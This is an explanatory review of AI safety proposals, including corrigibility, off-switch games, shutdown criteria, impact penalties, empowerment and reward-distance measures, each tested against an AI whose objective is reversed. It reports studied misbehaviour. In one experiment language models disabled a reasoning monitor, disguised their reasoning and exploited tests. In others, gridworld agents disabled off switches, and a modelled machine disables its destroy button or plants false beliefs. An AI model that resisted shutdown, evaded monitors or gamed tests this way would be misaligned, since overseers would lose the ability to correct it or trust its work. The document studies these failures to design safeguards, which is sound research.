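The basic transformation does not cover new systems the robot might build. Hudson extends it by also letting the robot refuse updates to those systems, and by penalising any action that creates an incorrigible one. The extension assumes the designers already know which actions create incorrigible systems.

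### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the transformation on an agent that had to cross two tiles on a small grid to reach a goal. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent had first pushed a button to disable that tile. One tile stood for the designated channel, whose requests Hudson wanted the agent to accept. The other stood for outside interference, which the agent was supposed to disable. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the results were as follows.

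| Training | Accepted shutdown (% of runs) | Disabled the designated channel (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| No ability to refuse | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1 | 3.1 |

The transformed agent accepted nearly every request because one came only 90% of the time. Agents that could not refuse often disabled the channel, so the transformation starts by letting the agent refuse without penalty. The transformed agent reached the goal in every run when the designated tile was already disabled.

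The rules of the grid suggest what a perfect agent with a reversed objective would do, though Hudson did not train one. The original reward is 32 points for reaching the goal and −0.5 for hitting a wall, with a discount of 0.95 per step. After an inner flip, hitting a wall on every step is worth up to 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 points, while reaching the goal loses 32, so the agent would stay where it was and keep hitting the wall. It would be willing to accept shutdown, but it would never cross the tile that sends the request.

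In a second experiment, agents earned points for picking fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 97.7% of runs, compared with 5.1% for the standard agent. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted one in 96.4% of runs, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go after the supervised fruit.

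Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this plan. When the prompt also mentioned that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73.4% of cases. When it described their goal as the transformed version of passing the tests, the figure fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. However, they still tried to exploit the tests in 92.2% of cases, compared with 87.0% without the transformation. The models only read the transformed goal in a prompt, so training them on it could give different results.

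In 2025, Thornley proposed another approach, which changes how a system compares outcomes. As Hudson summarises it, the system compares only runs of the same length, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown and run longer. For example, it can rank two runs that both end after three deliveries, but it cannot rank either against a run with four. Replacing R with −R reverses the ranking of runs of equal length and leaves runs of different lengths unranked, so this property is sign-blind. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance, and that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

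### Deferring to people because they know better

In all these designs, the designer adds a willingness to accept correction to an objective that does not supply it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to derive it from the objective itself. Their robot maximises a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It has a plan worth U to the person, and it can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the plan only if U is not negative.

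Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −10.

| Robot's choice | Maximises U | Maximises −U | Constant objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the plan and waits | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The helpful robot gains 5 points by waiting, because the person allows the plan when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −10. The reversed robot loses 5 points by waiting, because the person blocks exactly the plans it scores highest. It therefore prefers not to wait.

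The same holds for any probabilities. Let B be the plan's expected benefit, counting harmful cases as 0, and let H be its expected harm, counting beneficial cases as 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the helpful robot gains the smaller of B and H by waiting, compared with its next best choice. Their paper doesn't cover the reversed robot, but the result for it follows from their payoffs. The reversed robot scores waiting at −B, acting at H − B and switching itself off at 0. By waiting, it would lose B + max(H − B, 0), the larger of B and H, compared with its best choice. It therefore bypasses the person and acts if it expects more harm than benefit, and switches itself off if it expects more benefit.

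Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend building robots that are uncertain about their objective, because uncertainty strengthens a helpful robot's incentive to wait. However, it also strengthens a reversed robot's incentive not to wait. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ, then B and H are both about 0.4σ, so doubling σ doubles both the helpful robot's gain from waiting and the reversed robot's loss.

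The result depends on the robot having the right kind of objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues describe a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging anyone.

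Even a helpful robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should ignore the toddler's attempts to switch it off, because it has a roughly accurate estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

This kind of deference is not sign-blind, so proving that a system defers for this reason would rule out −U. But it gives no protection if the sign is wrong, because the reason to defer disappears. Hudson's bonus δ still works after an inner flip, but it can't be used to determine the sign of G.

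### The case for repair

People who favour building in corrigibility can reply that correction helps most when the sign is reversed. Replacing −R with R raises the robot's score on the designers' objective from −10 to 10 for every later delivery, whereas correcting a robot that already has R gains nothing. This is a good argument for corrigibility, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem, the request arriving in time, and the robot being safe to switch off.

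If staff notice each wrong handover with probability 0.2, they can expect 1/0.2 = 5 wrong handovers, including the one they notice, before they stop the robot. There is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that they miss all of the first ten. OpenAI's GPT-2 run would have stopped on command, but nobody gave the command because the team was asleep.

The reversed objective can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose R gives the robot 2 points for recording each delivery in the ward's log. Under −R, the robot loses 2 points for each delivery it records, so it keeps no log. It still counts as corrigible, because it isn't doing this to avoid correction and would leave the log blank even if updates were impossible. But if the missing log cuts the chance of noticing each error from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected number of wrong handovers rises from 5 to 20. Hudson acknowledges that systems may prevent shutdown as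 an unintended side effect of other actions.

A request can also come too late. Holtman warns that the discovery of a flaw "might not always be a survivable event", so he recommends making the original objective as safe as possible even if the agent is corrigible. If the first wrong drug is fatal, correction protects only later patients. The request also has to come through the right channel. Hudson's gridworld agent was supposed to disable interference from other channels, so a reversed robot built this way might obey the shutdown button but lock the door against a nurse who tries to take the drug from its hand.

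A corrigible robot with the right objective will also accept an update that reverses that objective. Hudson warns that people could use the update channel to replace a socially beneficial goal with one that serves private interests. The designers therefore need to control who can update the robot and which updates they can make.

### Where people's interests come back in

Carey and Everitt set out the conditions, besides obedience, that must hold for a shutdown button to keep people safe. In their model, U is the real utility of the person in charge, and a utility of 0 is neutral.

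| Criterion | What it requires | Mentions U? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The system shuts down completely whenever somebody requests it | No |
| Vigilance | People request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has a lower expected U than stopping | Yes |
| Caution | Shutting the system down would leave people with an expected U of at least 0 | Yes |

Carey and Everitt prove that a system gives people an expected utility of at least 0 if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, a combination they call shutdown instructability. Of these three criteria, only obedience holds equally for a helpful objective and its negation, because its definition refers only to requests and shutdowns. The other two depend on whether people are better or worse off.

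Suppose the reversed hospital robot is obedient and can be switched off safely. If staff recognise every wrong drug before the robot hands it over, they stop every delivery, so the utility is 0 and the regret is 10, half what it would be if they stopped none. If they recognise only one in five, the robot is just as obedient, but the expected utility is 0.8 × (−10) = −8 and the regret is 18.

Caution matters because a system can make itself indispensable. If the robot also ran the ward's ventilators, staff might be right to leave it on even though it was handing out the wrong drugs. Carey and Everitt mention that abruptly switching off a system that controls an electricity network could be dangerous.

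Designers could try to build in all three criteria as constraints on the system's behaviour. Carey and Everitt show that this works in principle, but note that the constraints on vigilance and caution require access to U. A designer who could supply U could have the system maximise it instead. The constraints would also be vulnerable to the same sign error. If the program contained −U by mistake, it would count staff as vigilant when they stopped every delivery that was about to help a patient. In practice, designers would have to approximate these criteria, for example by training a system to explain the consequences of its plans. For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest penalising large or irreversible effects, which does not require precise knowledge of U.

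Neither form of indifference guarantees vigilance. Carey and Everitt assume in their proofs that an indifferent system will keep people well enough informed, but note that causal indifference gives it no incentive to do so. A system with −R could therefore meet the obedience criterion and still leave staff unaware that anything needs correcting.

They also define a system as non-obstructive if people remain at least as well off with it on as with it off, even after their utility function changes. They prove that a system has this property for all changes that leave people vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Replacing people's utility U with −U is one such change, provided they stay vigilant, and relative to their interests it amounts to reversing the system's objective. The theorem therefore makes the repair argument precise by showing that obedience protects people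 from an inverted objective as long as they can recognise the inversion and ask the system to stop.

### Microsoft's draft rules

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* applies similar requirements to the company's own models. Its stated aim is to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Microsoft released the code as a draft in September 2026 and announced a public consultation in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The draft should guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

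*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft rules bar models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning. The first rule is a form of obedience that applies whatever a model is trying to achieve. The second supports vigilance, because people who can read a model's reasoning are more likely to notice that its objective is wrong.

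As its rationale, Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct cites the difficulty of containing, controlling and aligning superintelligent systems, which it predicts will arrive within a decade. It calls this "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

How well such rules would survive a sign error depends on how developers implement them. If a model learns to accept shutdown from the same training signal as everything else, an outer flip would train it to resist shutdown. An external power switch would still work, unless the model had learned to interfere with it.

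## Penalising impact and preserving options

A corrigible robot can still do permanent damage before anybody corrects it. Designers can try to limit that damage by adding an impact penalty to the system's signal, making it R − λP, where P measures how much the system changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had in mind goals such as "filter spam", which a very powerful system could achieve by shutting down the internet. They looked for a general measure of impact, rather than a list of every outcome to avoid, that would keep a system from changing the world extensively, "even if it is given a simple or dangerous goal". An inverse objective is a dangerous goal, so we can use one to test whether an impact penalty achieves this.

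### What to compare the world with

Impact is measured against a baseline, the world that counts as unchanged, and designers have to choose that baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used small grid environments to show how the obvious choices of baseline fail.

An impact penalty can use the starting state as its baseline. Suppose a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so the system takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

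Another possible baseline is the world in which the system had never acted. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the system earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so keeping it intact counts as impact. After collecting its reward, the system therefore puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its measured impact. This behaviour is called offsetting.

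The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The system is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, the calculation projects both worlds forward with no further action, then compares them. This baseline can also fail. If the system is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the penalty misses any harm the system causes that the crash would also have caused, such as spilled coffee. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

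### Relative reachability

The designers also need a measure of how far apart the two worlds are. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

reach(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount. With γ = 1, this is the highest possible probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline state s′:

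d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0 ).

The system receives its task reward minus λ·d. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the system can get back to the baseline, would be as large for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability grows with the number of states the system can no longer reach. For example, if a box blocks the way, pushing it into a corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it aside, because the system can never get it out of the corner.

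### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the system does not pursue but must stay able to pursue. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total of auxiliary reward i that the system could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued reward i as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

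Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |,
Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),
R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Suppose two auxiliary rewards are worth 6 and 4 if the system does nothing, and 3 and 5 if it knocks over a shelf. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so knocking over the shelf reduces the system's reward by 0.4λ.

### Penalising losses or all change

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains in what a system can do. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage systems from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the system off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any auxiliary reward. Hiding from them preserves its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage hiding. A penalty on all change treats hiding as a large impact, because the system ends up far more able to pursue those rewards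 than if it had done nothing.

The calculation also has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the system stays on, with a discount of 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The difference between disabling the off switch now and disabling it one step later is only 1 point, while the difference between disabling it now and never disabling it is the full 250.

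Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in an off-switch environment. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all change left it alone. But they warn that penalising all change can also obstruct desirable changes.

### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. In each, the agent could do its task with or without a particular fault: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet that was on its way to somebody.

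| Agent | Faults it committed |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
| AUP, losses only | Off switch |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP, all change, stepwise baseline | None |

The last agent planned with a perfect model of the grid, but a version that learned by trial and error, without looking ahead, still disabled the off switch. The results are more informative about the choices of baseline and how to treat gains than about reachability itself, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two choices.

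In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and could disturb fragile green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a network that had learned to compress the screen into one number. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

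| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells, easy | About 75% | About the same |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell reduced side effects further in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. In the last task, it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. Surprisingly, four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could only guess why.

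### What the penalty leaves out

The task objective R appears only in the first term of R_AUP. The penalty depends on how the world works, the baseline and the auxiliary rewards, so replacing R with −R doesn't change it. The relative reachability penalty doesn't change either. Incurring a penalty of λ per unit of impact is therefore a sign-blind property, as was incurring the KL penalty for changes in GPT-2's text.

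The auxiliary rewards do not favour the correct objective over its negation either. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so a reward function r is exactly as likely as 1 − r, which ranks the states in the opposite order. They describe such rewards as "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function", and present this as a strength, because the designers need not know the correct objective to protect it. In the crate environment, five random rewards were enough. They explain that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to change together. Breaking factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to achieve almost any goal that involves the factory, including the one the designers should have specified.

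Measuring impact requires some idea of what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe a machine that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison, so the designers have to specify that human lives matter more than orbits. But they can list what matters without specifying which changes are improvements. For example, if the list includes a patient's health, curing the patient and poisoning them both count as impact.

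### The hospital robot with a penalty

Suppose handing over either drug has an impact of 1 and waiting has none. At λ = 2, the robot with R scores 10 − 2 = 8 for the right drug and hands it over. The robot with −R scores 8 for the wrong drug and hands that over. Above λ = 10, both robots wait. No value of λ prevents the harmful handover without also preventing the helpful one, because the penalty is the same for both.

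If the two drugs have different impacts, the result depends on which impact is larger.

| Impact of right drug | Impact of wrong drug | Robot with R helps if | Robot with −R harms if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | λ < 10 | λ < 10 |
| 1 | 3 | λ < 10 | λ < 3.3 |
| 3 | 1 | λ < 3.3 | λ < 10 |

In the second row, any λ between about 3.3 and 10 allows the cure and prevents the poisoning. In the third row, the same values do the reverse.

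The general condition follows from a threshold that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove for penalties of this form. A system stops acting once λ reaches the largest ratio of an action's gain over the baseline to its impact. Write b(a) for how much better action a is than waiting, by the designers' own R, and I(a) for its impact. A value of λ that permits help and blocks harm exists if and only if

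max over a of b(a)/I(a) > max over a of −b(a)/I(a).

Per unit of impact, the most good an agent can do must exceed the most harm it can do. The definition of impact does not guarantee this.

Relative reachability satisfies the condition in some cases. Suppose a patient can be ill, cured or dead, and the robot can cure an ill patient or kill any living one. While the patient is ill, all three states are reachable. A cure makes one of them unreachable, so its impact is 1/3. A death makes two unreachable, so its impact is 2/3. Killing the patient therefore has twice the impact of curing them, and any λ from 15 to just under 30 separates the robots.

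But if an untreated patient soon dies, the baseline leads to death, after which only one state is reachable. The wrong drug also leads to death, so it has no impact. The right drug makes a second state reachable, so a penalty on all change applies only to the cure. If λ is large enough, the helpful robot lets the patient die, while the penalty doesn't restrain the reversed robot at all. A penalty on losses alone would apply to neither drug.

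With a constant objective, any positive λ makes the robot wait if every other action has some impact. Its regret is 10, instead of anywhere from 0 to 20. An outer flip turns the penalty into a bonus. At λ = 12, with an impact of 1 for both drugs, the robot waits after an inner flip, but after an outer flip it gives the wrong drug a score of 10 + 12 = 22. Raising λ as a precaution makes this error worse.

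### Adjusting the penalty from experience

Overman and Bayati revived AUP for language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models, and measure how far each score departs from its value for a cautious default action. They also adjust λ after every step:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

Here ℓ is the loss people observe (from 0 to 1), α is the loss rate they will tolerate, and η is the step size. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below if the default action is harmless and every other action has some penalty.

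One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Without a penalty, the agent in one game had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49.0. Always taking the most ethical action earned 35.0. In a coding test with a deliberately misaligned agent, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the targets.

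The loss ℓ adds a human judgement of which outcomes are bad, which AUP left out. If both drugs have an impact of 1, and λ starts at 0 with η = 1 and α = 0.05, each wrong drug the reversed hospital robot gives raises λ by 0.95. After 11 wrong drugs, λ is 10.45 and the robot waits. λ then falls by 0.05 per step until the robot gives the wrong drug again, which in the long run happens once every 20 steps. The robot with R causes no losses, so its λ never rises and it keeps helping. The method therefore treats R and −R differently, but only after harm has happened and people have recognised it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

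### The case for bounded impact

People who favour impact penalties can accept all this and still defend them, because the penalties limit impact under both R and −R. If a robot can gain at most 10 points over waiting, it never takes an action with an impact above 10/λ, which is 5 when λ = 2. The reversed robot may hand over the wrong drug, but it will not burn down the pharmacy if doing so has an impact of 50.

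Turner and colleagues treat writing an objective as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch what the system does, and correct it. A bad first attempt does little harm if the system has not badly damaged the world before the correction arrives and does not resist it. In their words, misspecification "may be inevitable, but it need not be disastrous". This is a good reason to use a penalty against large-scale destruction, but a weak reason to use one against harms about the size of the task, because a λ that permits the task usually permits those harms too.

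The limit also applies to each action separately. With a stepwise baseline, a thousand wrong drugs with an impact of 1 each all pass a limit of 5. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related worry, that a series of low-impact systems could together have a large impact. Naiff and Goel report that a penalty on a system's own gains in ability can also fail if the system builds a second machine, because the penalty does not count what a separate machine can do. Turner states in the introduction to his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that he does not present an approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

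A limit on impact restricts the size of a change, whether the change is for better or worse. This makes it different from a guarantee that people end up no worse off than if the system were switched off.

### Getting work out of a low-impact system

A low-impact system is safest when it does nothing. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could collect no more auxiliary reward. The penalty then equalled the scale it was divided by, which made the goal worth 1 − λ, and the agent never went there when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, the agent also stopped moving when λ was large.

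For the hospital robot, a λ that makes both versions wait prevents a loss of 10 points if the sign is reversed and gives up 10 points if it is correct. This λ is worth using only if a reversed sign is more likely than a correct one. If giving the wrong drug lost 100 points instead of 10, the λ would be worth using whenever the probability of a reversed sign was above 1 in 11.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large λ and lowering it until the system does something useful. They warn that there may be no safe range, because many small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the system straight from idleness to dangerous behaviour. They therefore looked for ways to exempt the impact that people want.

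The simplest approach is to exclude the content of the system's messages from the penalty. This confines the danger to the messages, but they can still be very dangerous, and an adviser with a reversed objective would do its harm through them.

A second way is to make the exemption depend on success. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random process picks one if the system is off. If the stock beats all the others, people announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, so the system can make success more likely, but a successful world must look like one that a lucky random pick could have produced. Armstrong and Levinstein do not consider a reversed adviser, which would aim for the worlds where the advice fails, and the penalty as they define it doesn't cover those worlds.

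Their third proposal splits the work between two systems. In the example, a laser needs two coordinates to hit an approaching asteroid. Each system supplies one coordinate and calculates its impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss. Each output therefore counts as harmless, but together they allow the laser to deflect the asteroid. If either system has a negated task objective, the laser misses.

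### From the machine's abilities to other people's

AUP and relative reachability preserve the machine's options, on the assumption that this also preserves people's. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead adds the rewards that others can expect after the machine has finished, weighted by a coefficient c. If a patient scores the right drug at 10 and the wrong one at −10, the reversed robot scores the wrong drug at 10 − 10c and the right one at −10 + 10c. With c above 1, it hands over the right drug despite its own objective. This term is not sign-blind, but somebody has to supply the patient's scores with the correct sign.

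### Empowerment and two buttons

Some researchers want to help people without having to know their goals. They use empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment is the largest amount of information that their actions can carry about what happens next:

max over p(a) of Σ p(a, s′) · log₂[ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ].

Here a is the action, s′ is the resulting state, and p(a) is how often the person takes each action. Suppose a patient has two buttons, labelled "medicine" and "water", and is equally likely to want either.

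| What the machine does | Empowerment (bits) | Patient who trusts the labels gets their wish | Patient who knows what the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps the results | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the labels nine times in ten | 0.53 | 90% | 90% |
| Swaps the results nine times in ten | 0.53 | 10% | 90% |
| Always brings medicine | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always brings water | 0 | 50% | 50% |

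A machine that does the opposite of every command scores as highly as one that obeys. The same is true for any number of buttons, because permuting the outcomes changes which outcome each probability belongs to but not the sum. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar gap for a machine's own empowerment, which could stay the same if the machine destroyed a vase while gaining access to some other state.

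If the swap in the second row is fixed and easy to discover, the patient loses nothing once they know about it, because they can press "water" when they want medicine. In that case empowerment measures control correctly, and the labels are a matter of convention. This defence of empowerment fails if the first mistake is fatal, or if the swap is hidden and keeps changing. If the machine tosses a coin before each press and only the machine sees the result, the patient has no control at all, but a calculation that takes the coin as known still gives 1 bit.

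### Assistance experiments

*AvE* (2020) tested assistance by empowerment with real users. The assistant made it easier for people to reach a goal themselves, rather than reaching it for them. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct, but empowerment significantly raised people's success rate when the list was long or wrong.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) scaled up the idea with a learned estimate of how much a person's current action reveals about later states. Its experiments used the cooking game Overcooked, where a simulated person cooked and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

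| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three. The paper also proves that high empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward over a long horizon, if they can reach every state and all ways of distributing reward among the states are equally likely. That average gives equal weight to people who want patients well and people who want them ill, so the guarantee does not apply to any particular person.

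The paper acknowledges other risks. An assistant that preserves people's options might stop a couple from having a child, because parents can travel to fewer places, but it should not do so. The paper's formula also conditions on the current state and assumes that the person and the assistant share it. The hidden coin toss would violate that assumption. It is also "trivial to change the sign" so that an "assistive" agent minimises a person's empowerment. Finally, empowering one person can reduce another's empowerment, which is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

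*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. Whatever the program is for, the assistant writes the longest continuation that is sufficiently predictable according to another language model, and leaves the rest to the programmer. This saves programmers from typing routine code and lets them make the design decisions.

### Making human power the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI systems should pursue human power itself, which they cautiously judged might be safer than pursuing utility directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the goals that person could attain:

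power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ.

C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g, given a model of how people with that goal behave. The suggested value ζ = 2 favours reliable options over gambles. The sum covers every goal a person might have, so the machine does not need to identify the person's actual goal.

This measure can detect the swapped buttons. If we ignore discounting and assume that medicine and water are the only two goals, a patient with working buttons has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If the machine swaps the results and the patient trusts the labels, the probability of achieving either goal is 0 and the patient has no power at all. If the patient knows about the swap, they again have 1 bit of power.

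The result depends on the model of behaviour. Suppose a programmer reverses the model, so that it predicts a patient who wants medicine will press "water". Under this model, working buttons leave the patient powerless, so the machine swaps them to help. This is the negated planner from inverse reinforcement learning again. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss it, but they do call for independent testing of the model of behaviour and the choice of goals.

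The formula for combining many people's power gives most weight to those with least. At one setting of its parameter, taking away one person's last bit of power outweighs any gain to three others who have 1 bit each. In the hospital, a dead patient can attain nothing, so a machine that pursues this objective has a reason to avoid the wrong drug even if nobody has told it that health is good.

Heitzig and Potham use small models to derive how a machine with this objective behaves. It offers many options but not an overwhelming number. If people give a wrong command one time in ten and the discount factor is 0.99, it waits for one confirmation before it obeys. Other results are less welcome. In most cases the machine disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually lets people pause it, but not if they rely on it too much or are too likely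 to press the pause button. It may also give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make them less able to achieve their goals.

The 2026 objective was untested when the paper appeared, with experiments to follow in a companion paper. Its sign is as easy to reverse as any other objective's, and a machine that minimised human power would be worse than one that handed over the wrong drugs. As a partial safeguard against people depending on a system that fails, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it had a small probability of turning into a minimiser of human power.

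## Guarantees that exclude the inverse or the constant

A system can be obedient, low-impact and unable to influence what it learns, and still pursue −R. No combination of properties that hold equally for R and −R can rule out −R, so designers need at least one condition that refers to the intended objective or to evidence about it, such as a person's judgement that one outcome is better than another.

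### How much information the sign takes

One reliable comparison is enough to tell R from −R. If a nurse confirms that the right drug is better than the wrong one, this rules out −R, which ranks them in the opposite order, and a constant objective, which ranks them equally. The nurse's answer is evidence only if we assume it reflects what people want, which is a normative assumption like those inverse reinforcement learning requires.

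Finding a full ranking takes more information. There are n! ways to rank n outcomes without ties, and k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k of them, so finding the right one takes at least log₂(n!) bits. This is about 2.6 bits for three outcomes, 4.6 for four and 21.8 for ten, or at least 3, 5 and 22 comparisons. One of these bits is the sign, which distinguishes a ranking from its reverse.

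The structure of a task can supply some of the other bits. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues describe a system with two states that chooses in each state whether to stay or switch. It has four deterministic policies, but only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of those policies correspond to any reward function, so picking one takes 3.6 bits instead of 4.6. The structure cannot supply the sign, because if R produces a ranking, −R produces its reverse.

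### Capping the regret

Suppose the designers of the hospital robot require that a perfect optimiser of its objective lose at most 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. With −R the robot loses 100%, so it fails any cap below 100%. With a constant objective, a robot that waits when all options tie loses 50%. The robot whose scores for the right drug and waiting are swapped also loses 50%. The 40% cap excludes both, but a 60% cap would allow them.

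Even a regret cap of zero allows some wrong objectives. If the scores for waiting and the wrong drug are swapped, the right drug still scores highest, so the robot hands it over with zero regret. But when the ward runs out of the right drug, this robot hands over the wrong one instead of waiting.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a similar example to show how judging a learned objective by training a system on it and watching what it does can go wrong. An objective can pass this test but fail as soon as the environment changes, and a good objective can fail the test because the training went badly. They therefore propose comparing the objectives directly.

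### Measuring the distance to the intended objective

Their measure, EPIC, first removes potential shaping, the additions to a reward that cancel over a whole run. It then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two objectives' scores over a chosen spread of situations and actions. The distance is

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 ).

For R and −R the correlation is −1, so D is 1, its largest possible value. The first step turns a constant objective into all zeros. The correlation is then undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. EPIC therefore gives no distance for a constant objective, and a program that uses EPIC needs a separate check for this case. Both results follow from the definition, but Gleave and colleagues do not state them.

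STARC does give a constant objective a value. It standardises each objective, scales it to length 1, and, in the version that Skalse and Abate use, takes half the straight-line distance between the results. R and −R become opposite vectors of length 1, which end 2 units apart, so the distance between them is 1. A constant objective becomes zero when standardised and can't be scaled, so it stays 1 unit from any objective of length 1, which gives a distance of 0.5.

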